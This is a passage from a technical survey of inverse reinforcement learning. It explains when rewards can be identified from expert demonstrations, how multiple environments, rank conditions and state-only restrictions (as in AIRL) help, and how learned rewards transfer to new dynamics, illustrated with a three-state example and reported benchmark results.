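If rewards can depend on actions, even the gap between B and C cannot be recovered. Setting V = 0 gives R̂(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s), which is about −0.8 for left in A, −9.8 for right, and −3.5 for every action in B and C. A noisy agent with this reward behaves exactly like the expert. But this reward makes B and C equally good, so the agent still goes left 86% of the time after the controls are swapped. It earns about 1.3 on average under the true reward, compared with 7.7 for a noisy expert who responds to the swap.

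As with a perfect expert, the shaping depends on the old dynamics, so a reward identifiable up to shaping may fail to transfer. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2024 that a reward learned from one noisy expert transfers to dynamics close to the original.

A deadline can sometimes remove the ambiguity. An expert with one step left cares only about the immediate reward and a final payoff, while an expert with more time also considers later states. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the final payoff, the learner can identify the reward up to a constant from these changes in behaviour. In a deterministic environment with a long enough deadline, this works if the agent can wait in its starting state and reach every other state from there. An agent in A can't wait, so a deadline would not reveal R(A). The learner also needs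 to know the expert's action probabilities at each time step, and estimating them takes many recordings.

### How quickly the estimate improves

These results assume that the learner knows the expert's exact policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, May 2026) shows how accuracy improves with the number of recorded trajectories, n. The method looks for the weights under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best possible behaviour. The gradient is again a difference between feature expectations.

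They bound two errors. One is the squared error in the reward weights, with each change in the weights scaled by how strongly it affects the expert's behaviour. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's paths and the learner's, which is how much, on average, the learner underestimates the log probability of a path the expert takes. If some reward in the learner's class reproduces the expert's behaviour, both errors shrink as 1/n. Earlier bounds on how far the learned reward falls short of the best in its class shrank only as 1/√n. Reducing such a bound to a tenth takes 100 times as much data at the old rate and 10 times as much at the new one.

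In a deterministic environment with d features and n trajectories, the KL divergence is about d/(2n) for large n. With 10 features and 1,000 trajectories, it is about 0.005. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in this setting.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and that the reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features. It also requires a minimum number of trajectories. If no reward in this class fits the expert, the learner approaches the best approximation instead. Unlike their 2024 analysis, the theorem doesn't require the expert to visit every state. But it does require every change in the weights to affect the expert's behaviour in the demonstration environment, which excludes potential shaping by assumption. Otherwise, the result covers only the part of the reward that can be inferred from behaviour.

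The three-state example shows how the expert's carefulness affects the amount of data needed. Suppose each demonstration is a single choice in A, and rewards depend only on the state. If p is the probability of going left, the standard error of the estimated gap between B and C is

1 / (9η √(n p(1 − p)))

so the squared error is proportional to 1/n. The number of demonstrations needed for a standard error of 0.05 is roughly:

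| η | Expert goes left | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | 50,000 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 99.99% | 40,000 |

An expert who chooses almost at random reveals little about the reward because it barely affects their choices. A very careful expert makes so few mistakes that the learner has little to count.

### Prediction and transfer

Predicting the expert's paths accurately is enough to imitate it in the same environment, but behavioural cloning can do that too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that cloning has the same 1/n rate when a simple formula with d features describes the expert's policy. They also prove that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to their IRL method with rewards of the form (1/η) log π(a | s), the kind that failed after the swap. So within a single environment, IRL needs less data only if the expert's reward is simpler to describe than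 its policy.

A learner can also predict the expert's choices accurately even when its reward estimate has a large error. Suppose that during the demonstrations left leads to B with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49. The expert then goes left 50.9% of the time. After 1,000 demonstrations, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1.76. A learner whose estimate is too low by that amount puts the gap at −0.76, so it prefers C. It still predicts that the expert goes left 49.3% of the time, an error of less than two percentage points. Under the original controls, however, it would go left only 20% of the time, compared with 86% under the true reward.

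Villin and colleagues use this to bound the loss in a new environment. They multiply the error that remains after the demonstrations by a factor that compares how strongly each part of the reward affects behaviour in the new environment with how much the demonstrations have revealed about that part. In this example, one demonstration under the original controls is about as useful as 1,200 under the nearly random ones.

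More data would eventually correct the estimated gap, but it would not reveal R(A), which has no effect on the expert's choices under either set of controls. To learn R(A), the learner has to watch the expert in an environment where staying in A is an option.

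## From 2016: Learning one reward from several environments

Since 2016, researchers have worked out which additional environments help identify a reward that one environment leaves ambiguous, how many are enough, and how a learner should choose them when demonstrations are hard to collect.

### Environments of the learner's choice

Amin and Singh separated two kinds of ambiguity. Some changes to a reward, such as adding a constant or switching from dollars to cents, never change how a perfect expert behaves in any environment. They called this representational unidentifiability and argued that it is harmless. The other kind, experimental unidentifiability, arises only because a single environment offers the expert limited choices. Their analysis assumes a perfect expert whose reward depends only on the state.

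If the learner can impose any transition law it likes, it can remove the second kind of ambiguity with very few environments:

1. Put the states in pairs, and let the expert either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. The expert's choices eliminate half the candidates for the best state. Repeat until one is left, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the expert either stay for ever or accept a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise.
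3. Raise p for the states where the expert stayed and lower it where the expert gambled, halving the range of possible values each time.

The state's reward is the value of p at which the expert is indifferent, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

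In the three-state example, this procedure would correct the reward of −1 in C that both the linear program and the projection algorithm produced. An agent with that reward refuses a 25% chance of reaching B, but the true expert accepts it, so observing this one choice is enough to rule out the learned reward.

Because few experimenters can change environments this freely, Amin and Singh also considered a learner that must choose from a fixed list. Each observed policy rules out some rewards, and their greedy algorithm picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of those remaining. The algorithm needs at most n ln(V/ε) environments to get within ε of the best result that any strategy can guarantee with n environments, where V is the initial volume of possible rewards.

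They tested an approximate version on 10 × 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the others had none. The learner chose where to put walls and then saw the expert's whole policy. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square was 0.27 for the greedy algorithm and 0.97 for the better of two random strategies. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so it could make a square with a reward of 1 look almost empty. With only one maze, the error was above 5 even for the best choice of maze and settings.

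### Counting mistakes

Outside a laboratory, the learner may be unable to choose its environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for one person on a series of tasks. Each task has its own dynamics and known reward, such as a bonus for parking a car. The person also has a fixed, unknown reward that applies to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal falls short by more than ε.

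Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the rewards not yet ruled out, and the agent always plans with the reward at the centre. The agent makes a mistake when its policy is worse than the person's by more than ε under the true reward. Because the same policy was at least as good as the person's under the central reward, the true reward must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm discards the other half and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around what is left.

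Each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, and the volume can't shrink for ever because a small region around the true reward always survives. With d unknown reward values, this limits the total number of mistakes to

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

This limit holds for any sequence of tasks, even one that an opponent picks to cause the most mistakes. ε refers to values multiplied by 1 − γ, so when γ = 0.9 an ε of 0.1 corresponds to a regret of 1. If R(C) is fixed at 0, the three-state example has two unknown values, and the agent makes at most 48 mistakes. With 100 states the limit is about 119,000. Amin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a limit that grows more slowly than d log(1/ε). An agent that chooses its own tasks needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many states there are.

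The agent may never learn the true reward. If every task is the same, it makes one mistake, copies the demonstration from then on, and neither learns nor needs to learn anything more. The theorem limits how many mistakes the agent makes but not when it makes them, so the agent could still make a serious mistake on a different task after a thousand identical ones.

The person also has to notice each mistake. If the person demonstrates single trajectories rather than whole policies, the demonstration has to start in the state where the agent went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach it. The limit then grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

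### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues asked the same question about noisy experts and rewards that can depend on actions. One noisy expert identifies the reward up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state. Suppose a learner knows the policies π₀ and π₁ of two experts who share a reward but have different dynamics or discount factors. Each policy gives a formula for the reward, and the two formulas have to agree:

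V₀(s) − γ₀ Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) V₀(s′) − [ V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) ] = (1/η) log[ π₁(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

The learner knows the right-hand side. The unknowns are the values V₀ and V₁, two numbers per state, and each state-action pair gives one linear equation. Adding a constant to the reward raises both sets of values without changing either policy, so the equations cannot determine that constant. Cao and colleagues call the two environments "value-distinguishing" if the equations leave essentially nothing else undetermined, and prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant.

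Their definition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test. Let E be the table that copies a number attached to each state onto all of that state's actions. With the same discount factor in both environments, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

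rank[ E − γP₀, E − γP₁ ] = 2|𝒮| − 1

The rank is the number of independent columns in the combined table, which has one row per state-action pair and two columns per state. It depends only on the transition laws, so researchers can calculate it before collecting any demonstrations.

### The condition in the three-state example

The combined table for the three-state example has six columns, so its rank has to be 5. Take the original controls as one environment and the swapped controls as the other. A change to the reward escapes both experts only if it is potential shaping in both environments, with a potential Φ in one and Ψ in the other. Up to a sign, the shaping terms are:

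| Pair | Original controls | Swapped controls |
|---|---|---|
| Left in A | Φ(A) − 0.9Φ(B) | Ψ(A) − 0.9Ψ(C) |
| Right in A | Φ(A) − 0.9Φ(C) | Ψ(A) − 0.9Ψ(B) |
| Either action in B | 0.1Φ(B) | 0.1Ψ(B) |
| Either action in C | 0.1Φ(C) | 0.1Ψ(C) |

The two columns must match in every row. The rows for B and C make Φ and Ψ equal there, and the rows for A then require Φ(B) = Φ(C). This leaves two free values, Φ(A) and the shared value in B and C, so the rank is 6 − 2 = 4.

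The second expert still helps, because the reward (1/η) log π(a | s), which reproduced the first expert's behaviour and failed after the swap, no longer fits. The learner can now infer that B is worth 1 more per step than C, even if it allows rewards to depend on actions. But it can't compare A with either of them, so it might still assign A a reward of 2 and stay there when it can.

Adding a second discount factor under the original controls would have the same effect as the swap and would also leave the rank at 4. Rolland and colleagues show that when only the discount factor differs, the actions must have sufficiently varied effects. In this example, the actions have different effects only in A.

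Suppose that in the swapped environment, left in B also leads back to A. The shaping term for left in B becomes Ψ(B) − 0.9Ψ(A), while the term for right in B is still 0.1Ψ(B). Both must equal 0.1Φ(B), so Ψ(A) = Ψ(B). All the potentials are then equal, the rank is 5, and the reward is fixed up to a constant. Both changes are necessary, because adding the path back to A without the swap would again give a rank of 4.

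The expert's choice in B now depends slightly on R(A). With η = 0.2, an expert in B goes back to A about 43% of the time if R(A) = 0 and about 46% if R(A) = 2. A learner would need to see about 750 choices in B for that difference to reach two standard errors.

### Transfer without full identification

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward in any environment with an exogenous variable, a part of the state that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. Adding a bonus for every rainy day leaves every expert's behaviour the same, because no action makes rain more likely.

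A bonus like that is also harmless in any new environment where the agent still can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore consider a less demanding requirement, that every reward that fits two experts also produces optimal behaviour in a given third environment. This holds when a third expert, acting in that environment, would reveal nothing about the reward that the other two had not. Another rank condition is necessary and sufficient for this.

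In the three-state example, the original and swapped controls together meet this condition for every environment in which A leads to B or C with some probabilities and the agent cannot leave B or C. They do not meet it if the agent can stay in A.

Rolland and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 100 squares where the wind blew in one of four directions, drawn at random at each step. The wind made it impossible to identify the reward. Each expert up to the fourth, acting under a different mix of winds, revealed more about the reward, but further experts added nothing. A reward that fitted four experts gave the optimal policy under a new mix of winds, even though it was not the true reward.

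They also used a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Identifying the reward in this 400-state model required a rank of 799, but two firms facing shocks of different sizes gave only 552. The recovered reward still predicted how the firm would invest when the shocks were at least 15 times as large. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), two firms were enough to identify it exactly.

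### Why the rank condition fails with finite data

The rank condition either holds or fails, but a learner has only estimates of the experts' policies. Cao and colleagues had already warned that small errors in those estimates could matter a great deal if the equations were close to losing a rank. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 how severe the effect of such errors can be.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9. In the first environment, both actions lead to state 0 with probability 0.75, so the expert's choice has no effect and the expert picks at random. In the second, the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.25, except that one action taken in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

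Suppose the learner recovers the reward with its sign reversed, so that it penalises state 1. The reversed reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost as well. With β = 0.01 and η = 1, the true reward makes the second expert choose the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, and the reversed reward predicts 49.8%. The learner would need to see around 50,000 choices in that state to tell the two rewards apart with any confidence.

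In a new environment, one action in state 1 leads to state 0, and every other choice leads to state 1. An agent with the true reward tries to stay in state 1, while an agent with the reversed reward keeps leaving it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the loss as about 4.81. Without the entropy bonus, it would be 4.5 out of a possible 9.5.

### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments geometrically. Each possible reward is a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. The rewards that fit a noisy expert form a flat sheet that passes through the true reward in the directions of potential shaping. Finite data can only narrow the reward down to a region near the sheet. A second expert, in the other environment, gives a second sheet at a different tilt. If the sheets cross steeply, only a small region is close to both, but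 if they are almost parallel, rewards far from the true one can be close to both.

Principal angles measure the tilt. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one sheet and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The first is always zero, because adding a constant is potential shaping in every environment. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If the learned reward is within a distance r of each sheet, its distance from the true reward, ignoring constants, is at most

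r / sin(θ₂/2)

For the two environments that gave a rank of 5 in the three-state example, θ₂ is about 9°, so an error can grow by a factor of almost 13.

This leads to a guarantee for transfer to any environment. Suppose each of the two experts falls short of the best possible behaviour under the learned reward by at most ε̂. Then for every transition law P,

Regret(π̂; R, P) ≤ C ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2)

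where C depends on the size of the problem and on how noisy the experts are. The theorem assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, which random starting states can ensure.

A second theorem covers a learner with only one expert. The regret in a new environment is at most a constant times the larger of ε̂ and the squared sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More demonstrations don't shrink the sine term, because it comes from the ambiguity that a single environment leaves. If the dynamics barely change, all the angles are small, so the reward transfers. With two experts, by contrast, a large second angle helps because it separates the sheets.

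The theorem's constants are very large. C contains the exponential of 2η/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, and the number of actions raised to a power greater than 1/(1 − γ). In the three-state example with η = 1, random starting states and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor multiplying ε̂ is more than 10²⁰. The learner would have to explain the experts' behaviour with impossible precision for the theorem to guarantee anything. The factor is even larger for more careful experts, because they choose the worse actions less often. Under a noise model that keeps bad actions more likely, it grows only polynomially with the horizon.

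Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm that finds a reward with a chosen ε̂. It repeatedly plans for the current reward in each environment and adjusts the reward by the difference between the planner's and the expert's visiting frequencies. The number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/ε̂². For two experts in the three-state example, with the absolute rewards adding up to at most 1, reaching an ε̂ of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 170,000 demonstrations from each expert. With a factor of 10²⁰ as well, the full guarantee is impractical to achieve even for three states. But this is a worst-case bound, and nobody has shown that real errors come close to it.

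Their experiment suggests that the angle is a useful guide even though the constants aren't. Two experts moved around a 6 × 6 grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. With probability β, the wind pushed the agent one extra square. The researchers varied β from 0.01 to 1 and recorded between 1,000 and a million trajectories per expert. They then tested the learned reward in a south wind, and on a calm grid where each control moved the agent in a different direction from before.

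Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased θ₂. The learned reward was then closer to the true one and gave smaller losses in both tests. In light winds, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's starting reward, as we would expect if the sheets were nearly parallel.

### Choosing the next environment

An experimenter can use the angle to choose a pair of environments, but not to decide how to divide a limited number of demonstrations among ten or a hundred environments. Villin and colleagues worked on that problem in 2026. Their algorithm repeatedly picks an environment from a fixed list and receives an expert demonstration in it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise level is known.

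Their limit on the regret in an environment is high if behaviour there depends heavily on parts of the reward that the demonstrations have revealed little about. Each part is a direction in the space of reward weights, so it may combine several weights. The learner estimates the limit for every environment on the list and selects the one with the highest estimate for the next demonstration.

These calculations use the current estimate of the reward, which is unreliable at first. The method therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the learner goes through all the environments in turn. Once its estimate is accurate enough in every direction that the environments can reveal, the learner starts to choose among them.

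After the warm-up, the regret in every environment on the list is at most about

d⋆ d_U / N

ignoring logarithms. N is the total number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments reveal between them, and d⋆ is a related measure of how noisy the demonstrations are. Ten times as many demonstrations reduce the limit to about a tenth. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner kept taking turns, the analysis would put the number of environments in place of d_U, so active choice has a better guarantee only when there are more environments than directions.

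For an environment that isn't on the list, the limit has a second term, which measures how much behaviour in that environment depends on directions that no environment on the list reveals. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't change this term. If the list contained only the original and swapped controls of the three-state example, the difference between R(A) and the other rewards would be such a direction. Revealing it would require adding an environment to the list where the agent could stay in A or return to it.

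Villin and colleagues first tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten environments to choose from and received 100 demonstrations. When all ten revealed the same things about the reward, every method did about equally well, including behavioural cloning. The differences appeared when the environments were diverse, either uniformly or with some much more unusual than others. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen:

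| Method | Uniformly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One robust policy from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Environment design, a 2024 method by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, searches for environments where the current reward is likely to do worst. There is no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs.

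With a single training environment, IRL did worse than cloning in both columns, as the learned reward had absorbed the old dynamics and was less useful in new ones than a copy of the expert's policy. With several training environments, IRL did better than cloning. In the uniformly diverse set, taking turns between environments reduced the regret from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them actively added little. Active choice helped more in the uneven set, because the learner could concentrate on the environments that provided new information.

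The second test used 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that taking turns reached with 100. The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations is based on this result. The theorem doesn't cover this version because it applies only after a warm-up. The two-phase version, which used a third of its demonstrations for the warm-up, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. In practice, nobody can calculate how long the warm-up should be, because the formula depends on the true reward.

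The learner often picked mazes with no solution. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are equally good. In a maze with a short route to a goal, the expert heads straight there and leaves most squares untested.

All of these environments were small enough for the learner to solve exactly, and it had to re-solve every environment it used each time it updated the reward. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to neural networks by treating only the final, linear layer as the unknown reward. The network would then also have to learn the features, but the guarantee assumes they are known in advance.

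## From 2017: Rewards that depend only on the state

A learner that has only one environment can reduce the ambiguity by requiring the reward to depend on the state but not on the action. This rules out many of the rewards that fit a single noisy expert. Ng and Russell used state-only rewards in 2000. In 2017 Fu, Luo and Levine built the restriction into a method that trains neural networks, which they adapted from an imitation method that was not designed to recover a reward. They proved that their method recovers the true reward up to a constant under certain conditions.

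### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that when the learner may choose any reward on state-action pairs, learning a reward and then optimising it reproduces the expert's visiting frequencies exactly. The reward serves only as a Lagrange multiplier that enforces this match, so a learner that only needs to imitate can match the frequencies directly and avoid the computation that IRL requires.

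In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and requiring an exact match would stop the learner from ever visiting them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, requires only an approximate match. A neural network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner changes its policy to visit pairs with a higher D, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and the two steps repeat. GAIL beat earlier methods by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks.

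D may look like a reward, but it only compares two policies. The best discriminator for a given learner is

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / [ d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a) ]

where d_E and d_π are the visiting frequencies of the expert and the learner. Once the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, and an agent that optimises a constant has no reason to prefer any action.

Stopping early gives unpredictable results. In the three-state example with the noisy expert, who goes left 86% of the time, D is higher in B (0.63) than in C (0.22) against a learner that goes left half the time in A. Against a learner that goes left 95% of the time, D is higher in C (0.74) than in B (0.47), because this learner goes to C less often than the expert does. Visiting frequencies also depend on the transition law, so any reward based on D reflects the training dynamics, as the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse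 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the discriminator a form that contains a reward. Their method, AIRL, uses

D = exp(f) / [ exp(f) + π(a | s) ]

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. The learner maximises log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). That is the reward f plus the entropy bonus of a noisy expert with η = 1. When the learner matches the expert, D is again ½, but now this means that f = log π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy.

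If f can be any function of state and action, it reproduces the expert but transfers badly. It is the same reward that kept the agent going left after the swap. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h are potential shaping. They can capture what the expert's choices imply about later states, so that g contains only the immediate reward. After training, the learner discards h and optimises g in the new environment.

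The theorem states that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant. It needs all of these conditions:

- The expert is noisy in the way the learner assumes, here with η = 1.
- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in a state leads to one certain next state.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
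- Training reaches its optimum, with f equal to log π_E(a | s) on every possible transition.

The proof is short. For such an expert, log π_E(a | s) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and writing δ(s) for h(s) − V(s) gives

g(s) − R(s) = δ(s) − γδ(s′)

The left-hand side doesn't depend on s′, so δ must be the same in every state that s can lead to. The links extend this equality to all states, so δ is constant and g − R is too.

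Fu and colleagues also proved a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, then a learned reward that produces the right behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

### The linking condition

In the three-state example, A can lead to B or C, so those two states are linked and δ(B) = δ(C). AIRL therefore recovers that B is worth 1 more per step than C. But no transition leads to A, so A is not linked to the other states and δ(A) can take any value. The discriminator can therefore reach its optimum with the reward of 2 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C that earlier kept an agent in A. An error of slightly more than 1 in R(A) is enough to lose the full 9.

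A path back to A during the demonstrations would fix this. If left in B led to A and right stayed in B, then B could lead to either state and all three would be linked. With action-dependent rewards, the learner needed both this path and a second expert under swapped controls. If the reward is assumed to depend only on the state, the second expert is unnecessary. Rolland and colleagues show that, given the same dynamics, one expert identifies a state-only reward exactly when two experts with different discount factors identify an action-dependent one.

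Linking can fail even when the agent can reach every state from every other. For example, an agent that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at every step always changes colour, so there are no links between black squares and white ones. Cao and colleagues describe the resulting ambiguity. With γ = 0.9, a learner can add 9 to the reward of every black square and subtract 10 from that of every white one. From a black square, the changes cancel over each pair of steps, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. From a white square, every path loses the same 10 in total. The expert's behaviour stays the same, but an agent that could stand still in a new environment might head for a black square and stop there. If the expert had been able to stand still on even one square, all the squares would have been linked.

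### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, in which one state had a reward of 1. AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped version when g also depended on the action.

They then changed two simulated tasks after learning the reward. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. It had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They trained a new policy on each learned reward in the changed environment. GAIL has no reward to optimise, so they transferred its policy unchanged. The table shows average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

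| Method | Reward depends on | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, copied policy | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL with a state-only reward came close to the result of training on the true reward. With an action-dependent reward, it did about as badly as the copied policy, because that reward still favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. In the ant task, the ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never used. It scored less than half of what training on the true reward produced, so the learned reward was useful but far from exact.

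GAN-GCL uses a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories. It also failed on most tasks even when no transfer was involved, so its scores here are weak evidence about transfer. Fu and colleagues did not train new policies on GAIL's discriminator, so the experiment shows that GAIL's policy transfers badly but doesn't test the discriminator as a reward.

Restricting the reward to the state can also make imitation worse. In the original half-cheetah task, where a two-legged robot runs, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811. The losses were much smaller on the other three tasks. On the undamaged ant, for example, AIRL scored 1,239 with the action-dependent reward and 1,089 with the state-only one.

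### Exact conditions

In 2021, Cao and colleagues objected that Fu and colleagues had not made clear what the linking condition requires of the agent's actions. For example, if there is only one action, and it can lead at random from any state to any other, then all states are linked. But the agent has no choices, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

Their exact condition compares the effects of different actions. Look for numbers v(s′), one for each state, that satisfy

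Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b) ] v(s′) = 0

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. If a state-only reward explains the expert, it is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the only solutions give every state the same number. In a deterministic environment, this is equivalent to linking. In a random one, linking is enough if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

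A small change to the three-state example shows why random environments need the extra condition. Suppose every action sends the agent to A with probability 0.1 and otherwise works as before. A can now lead to A, B or C, so all the states are linked. But every action returns the agent to A equally often, so R(A) doesn't affect its choices and the learner still can't recover R(A). The original proof fails because the expert's behaviour constrains only the average of δ over the possible next states.

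AIRL's separation of reward from shaping has a further problem in random environments. Suppose that both left and right can lead from A to B, with different probabilities. With a state-only g, f gives the transition from A to B the same value for both actions. But at the optimum, f would have to equal the log probability of the action taken, which can differ between left and right. Fu and colleagues treat f in such environments as a noisy estimate based on a single next state, so the separation is only approximate.

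Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which MDPs allow a learner to identify the reward. Their result for noisy experts with a deadline, which Cao and colleagues extended, doesn't require the reward to depend only on the state. In a deterministic environment, an expert who can't wait in the starting state still reveals the reward if every state can be reached, the deadline is long enough, and there are two routes back to the starting state whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1. The chessboard has no such pair, because every route back to the starting square takes an even number of steps. If the expert started in the corner of an 8 × 8 board and could stand still there, a deadline of 15 steps would be enough.

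### The random-matrix analysis

Several groups found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and some blamed the linking condition. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defended the method. They averaged the transition law over the expert's actions, which gives a table P_E with one row and one column per state. They claimed that, when γ is close to 1, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

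rank(P_E − I) = |𝒮| − 1

The learner doesn't know P_E, so Zhang and colleagues modelled it as random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely in each row. A table's singular values measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. One singular value of P_E − I is zero, and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. They concluded that large environments almost always meet the condition, and that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training.

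The rank condition is not sufficient, so the result about random tables doesn't settle the question. An environment with a single action can satisfy the condition even though every reward fits the agent's behaviour. The three-state example with slips also satisfies it, with a rank of 2, but R(A) is still unknown. Averaging over actions removes the differences between actions, which are the learner's only evidence about the reward. The proof shows that each change to the reward corresponds to one potential, up to a constant, but not that the change itself must be constant.

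If we draw a separate random table for each of two actions, Cao and colleagues' condition almost always holds. But both actions then spread the agent over all the states in nearly the same way. With 900 states, the largest singular value of the difference between the two tables is only about 0.09, so small errors in the estimated policy could cause large errors in the reward. Real environments are also less uniform than the random model, which lets the agent reach any state in one step. In a maze, it can reach only a few squares. Zhang and colleagues extended their proof to environments with a limited number of obstacles, and in their simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

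Their practical advice doesn't depend on the rank condition. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that trains only on the current policy's experience, because its updates are more stable, and then training the new policy with one that reuses old experience, because it needs less data. They report that this combination significantly improved transfer in tests with mazes and the disabled ant.

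### Transfer tests in 2026

AIRL's success in the maze has not always carried over to later tests. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, a page on a benchmark-results site, lists normalised transfer scores from May 2026. AIRL scored 6, against 29 and 96 for two other methods, NEAR and TRIRL. The page omits the settings, so AIRL may have used an action-dependent reward. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant* lists a score of 59 for AIRL during training but only 10 when a new policy learned from its reward.

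One possible cause, which Fu and colleagues had warned of, is that the discriminator keeps adapting to the learner's latest policy, so the final reward may no longer discourage mistakes that earlier policies made. A new policy trained from scratch can then make them again. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested learned rewards on Arctic shipping routes. New agents trained on the frozen rewards, then tried to reach destinations absent from the training data. They succeeded 59% of the time with a version of AIRL with a nonlinear reward, and 81% with the state-only reward from the original form of AIRL. Agents that moved at random succeeded 9% of the time. Agents trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator succeeded 62% of the time, with a much larger spread than those trained on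 the nonlinear AIRL reward. So a discriminator can still reward useful behaviour if it hasn't reached ½ everywhere, as the one trained against the coin-tossing learner had.

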